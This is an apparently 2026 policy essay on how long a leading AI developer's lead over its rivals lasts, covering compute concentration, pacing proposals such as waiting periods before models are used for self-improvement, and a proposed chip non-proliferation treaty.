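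Companies' internal models are better than the ones they sell. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's progress since October 2025 appears to be about 1.7 times as fast as before, or 1.9 times if its newest internal models are counted. Anyone who looks only at products will therefore notice an acceleration late.

It is harder to tell how many months ahead the internal models are. Anthropic gave a few organisations Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, so the public waited about two months for a model of that class in this case. If a company's internal model is two months ahead of its best product, an open-weight model that trails the product by three months trails the internal model by five. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, which would reduce the gap.

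Companies can also use far more compute on their own models than customers can afford. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference at roughly 10,000 times, a loose figure. A rival that had to pay market prices for every token would get less research out of the same model.

### Experiments still need chips

Faster thinking speeds up only part of AI research. Researchers also have to run experiments, which take time and chips however clever the researchers are. If experiments take up a share *e* of research time and AI makes everything else *a* times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by this factor:

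S = 1/(e + (1 − e)/a)

If experiments take up half of research time and AI does the rest ten times as fast, research as a whole runs only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the rest instantly, research would only be twice as fast. To do research five times as fast, the leader would have to cut the time it spends on experiments to less than a fifth of its current total research time. AI might manage this by choosing better experiments or testing ideas on smaller models.

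A chip shortage slows research at every company, but least at the one with the most chips. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years (*Dylan Patel*, 2026). According to 许's Chinese account of the interview, *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, the two companies took about 30 percent of the compute added in 2026 and would take 70 to 80 percent of what is added in 2028.

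Dylan Patel's explanation is that these companies earn more from each chip than anyone else. Anthropic reportedly makes about $50 million from a megawatt of computing that costs $10 million to $15 million to provide, so it can outbid other buyers. He also expects both companies to move compute from serving customers to research, which would give them a lasting advantage even without an intelligence explosion. That would still leave two companies in front, each able to check the other.

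### Leaks and close rivals

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that no technological lead in AI lasts, because researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, and rivals copy released models by distillation. The paper notes that the gap in test scores between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. But such a gap shrinks anyway as both sides approach full marks. The figures also predate most of the acceleration that METR measured, so they can't show how well rivals would keep up during an intelligence explosion.

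Theft of the leading model could end a monopoly faster than any leak. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he says in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), China could steal the leading model during an intelligence explosion. The stolen copy would soon be out of date, since research at five times today's speed would make ten months' progress in two. But a thief with plenty of chips could use the copy to speed up its own research in a way it couldn't before.

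The leading American companies are also close to one another in capability, and if they all use their own models for research, they may all accelerate together. That would prevent any one company from gaining a monopoly, but it would do little to reassure people in Brussels or Beijing, because all the companies would still answer to the US government.

### Turning a lead into power

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast AI changes society depends more on people and organisations than on the models. For instance, a model might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials would take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a leader would need years to turn a better model into economic or military dominance, and others could catch up in the meantime.

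This reply works well for factories, hospitals and armies, but less well for hacking, because a program that breaks into computers can be used without trials or the target's permission. A leader could conceivably use a few months' advantage to get into its rivals' systems and slow their research.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do research on its own. They see a growing gap between models' performance on tasks with checkable answers, which has improved rapidly, and their performance on open-ended tasks. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by the best AI agents. METR's figures also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so research as a whole may have sped up less than those figures suggest.

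Forecasts of AI progress differ a lot. In November, Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he had changed his mind and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical and thinks full automation of work is as likely to come after 2040 as before. But according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), even Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 percent. The two agree that either probability is high enough that a plan is needed.

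### A wait before using the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes such a plan for the United States. He rejects a pause but wants a law that includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace overall. The government could also block a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

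Outside testing would let someone other than the leader know what the best model can do, though it wouldn't change the size of the lead. For this to work, testers have to see internal models as well as products, and publish what they find. METR's redacted report shows how much a company may still withhold.

The limit on self-improvement would directly affect the lead, because a company that trained a significantly better model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

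*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the effects. Both use a mathematical model that Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, developed.

| Event | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
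| AI can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

Some of these delays are longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model. They are still short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic has also postponed one large training run by six weeks, which Lifland estimates delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants the race stopped altogether, was nearly speechless at the 14-day offer (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

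If only American companies had to wait before using new models for research, their lead over China would narrow. The best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind in December. After a 90-day wait, the leading American company would start using a model for research just before its Chinese rivals had one as good. It would keep somewhat more of its lead than this suggests, because the wait starts when training ends and the 93 days are counted from public release, which comes later.

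The effect among American companies depends on the law's wording. Anthropic's promise covers each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities". If a law used the same wording, a second-place company that only caught up with the leader would not have to wait, and could gain up to three months on it. A law that made every company wait after every new model would leave the ranking roughly as it was.

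Lifland would prefer to cap the compute a company can use for AI research. A cap would restrict the companies with the most chips but not smaller ones, so it would narrow the lead more reliably than a waiting period would. It would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary work for customers.

### Who gains from a speed limit?

Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that first called for a slowdown, acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the company winning the race should not set the pace, even if its chief executive's concern is genuine. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

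The details of the November plan only partly support the charge. A company that wanted protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A waiting period would also hurt the leader more than anyone else.

But Amodei also supports the three bills that would tighten controls on chips for China, which would weaken some of Anthropic's strongest competitors. The power to block releases could also favour closed developers, because officials would find it easier to approve a model that its maker can switch off than one whose weights nobody can recall. A law that applied the same standard of acceptable risk to both might therefore block more open-weight models and preserve the lead that the waiting period was supposed to reduce.

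### Spending the lead on safety

The leading country can slow down for about the length of its lead without falling behind. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing would provide "an extra year or two". That is longer than the American lead on either public or private tests. If America slowed down for two years, China would probably take the lead unless it slowed down too or tighter chip controls held it back.

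Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so only an agreement with China would give enough time. His group would pause American research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

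Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it expects to need a treaty. Chip controls make this harder, but they also give Washington something to offer in return. So far the two governments have agreed on much less than a treaty. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could prevent an accident from turning into a conflict, but it wouldn't affect who leads in AI.

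### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

The most detailed treaty proposals borrow from nuclear law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that they keep this promise. Only four other countries have nuclear weapons today.

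In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement under which countries without certification could not import advanced chips. A registry would list every such chip. Auditors could send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a slow answer might mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear technology because many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers.

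The plan assumes that better models will keep requiring much more compute. Belfield concedes that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case. Since then, Anthropic has trained frontier models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold at which governments were planning extra scrutiny. A commenter on the post about *AI 2027* argues that inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant or a huge data centre, but would hardly notice someone improving an existing model for $4,500. Controls on chips could still limit how many experiments a country runs and how many copies of a model it uses.

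Such a treaty would tend to preserve the existing lead. Countries that already had frontier developers would keep them, and the others would get chips in return for accepting inspections. The nuclear treaty had a similar imbalance, which the five nuclear powers tried to soften by promising to work towards disarmament.

Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies run frontier training with companies, and eventually bring the remaining projects into the partnership. Several governments would then oversee the leading model, which Belfield considers safer and more legitimate than leaving it to one company or country. But if the partnership succeeded, its members would have no competing projects, and everyone outside it would face something very close to a global monopoly.

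The treaty's effect would depend heavily on whether China joined. If China stayed out, the agreement would be a larger version of today's export controls. If it joined and passed inspection, it could buy the advanced chips that the United States now withholds, and the American lead would probably shrink. China would therefore have a reason to sign, but Congress is tightening the chip controls.
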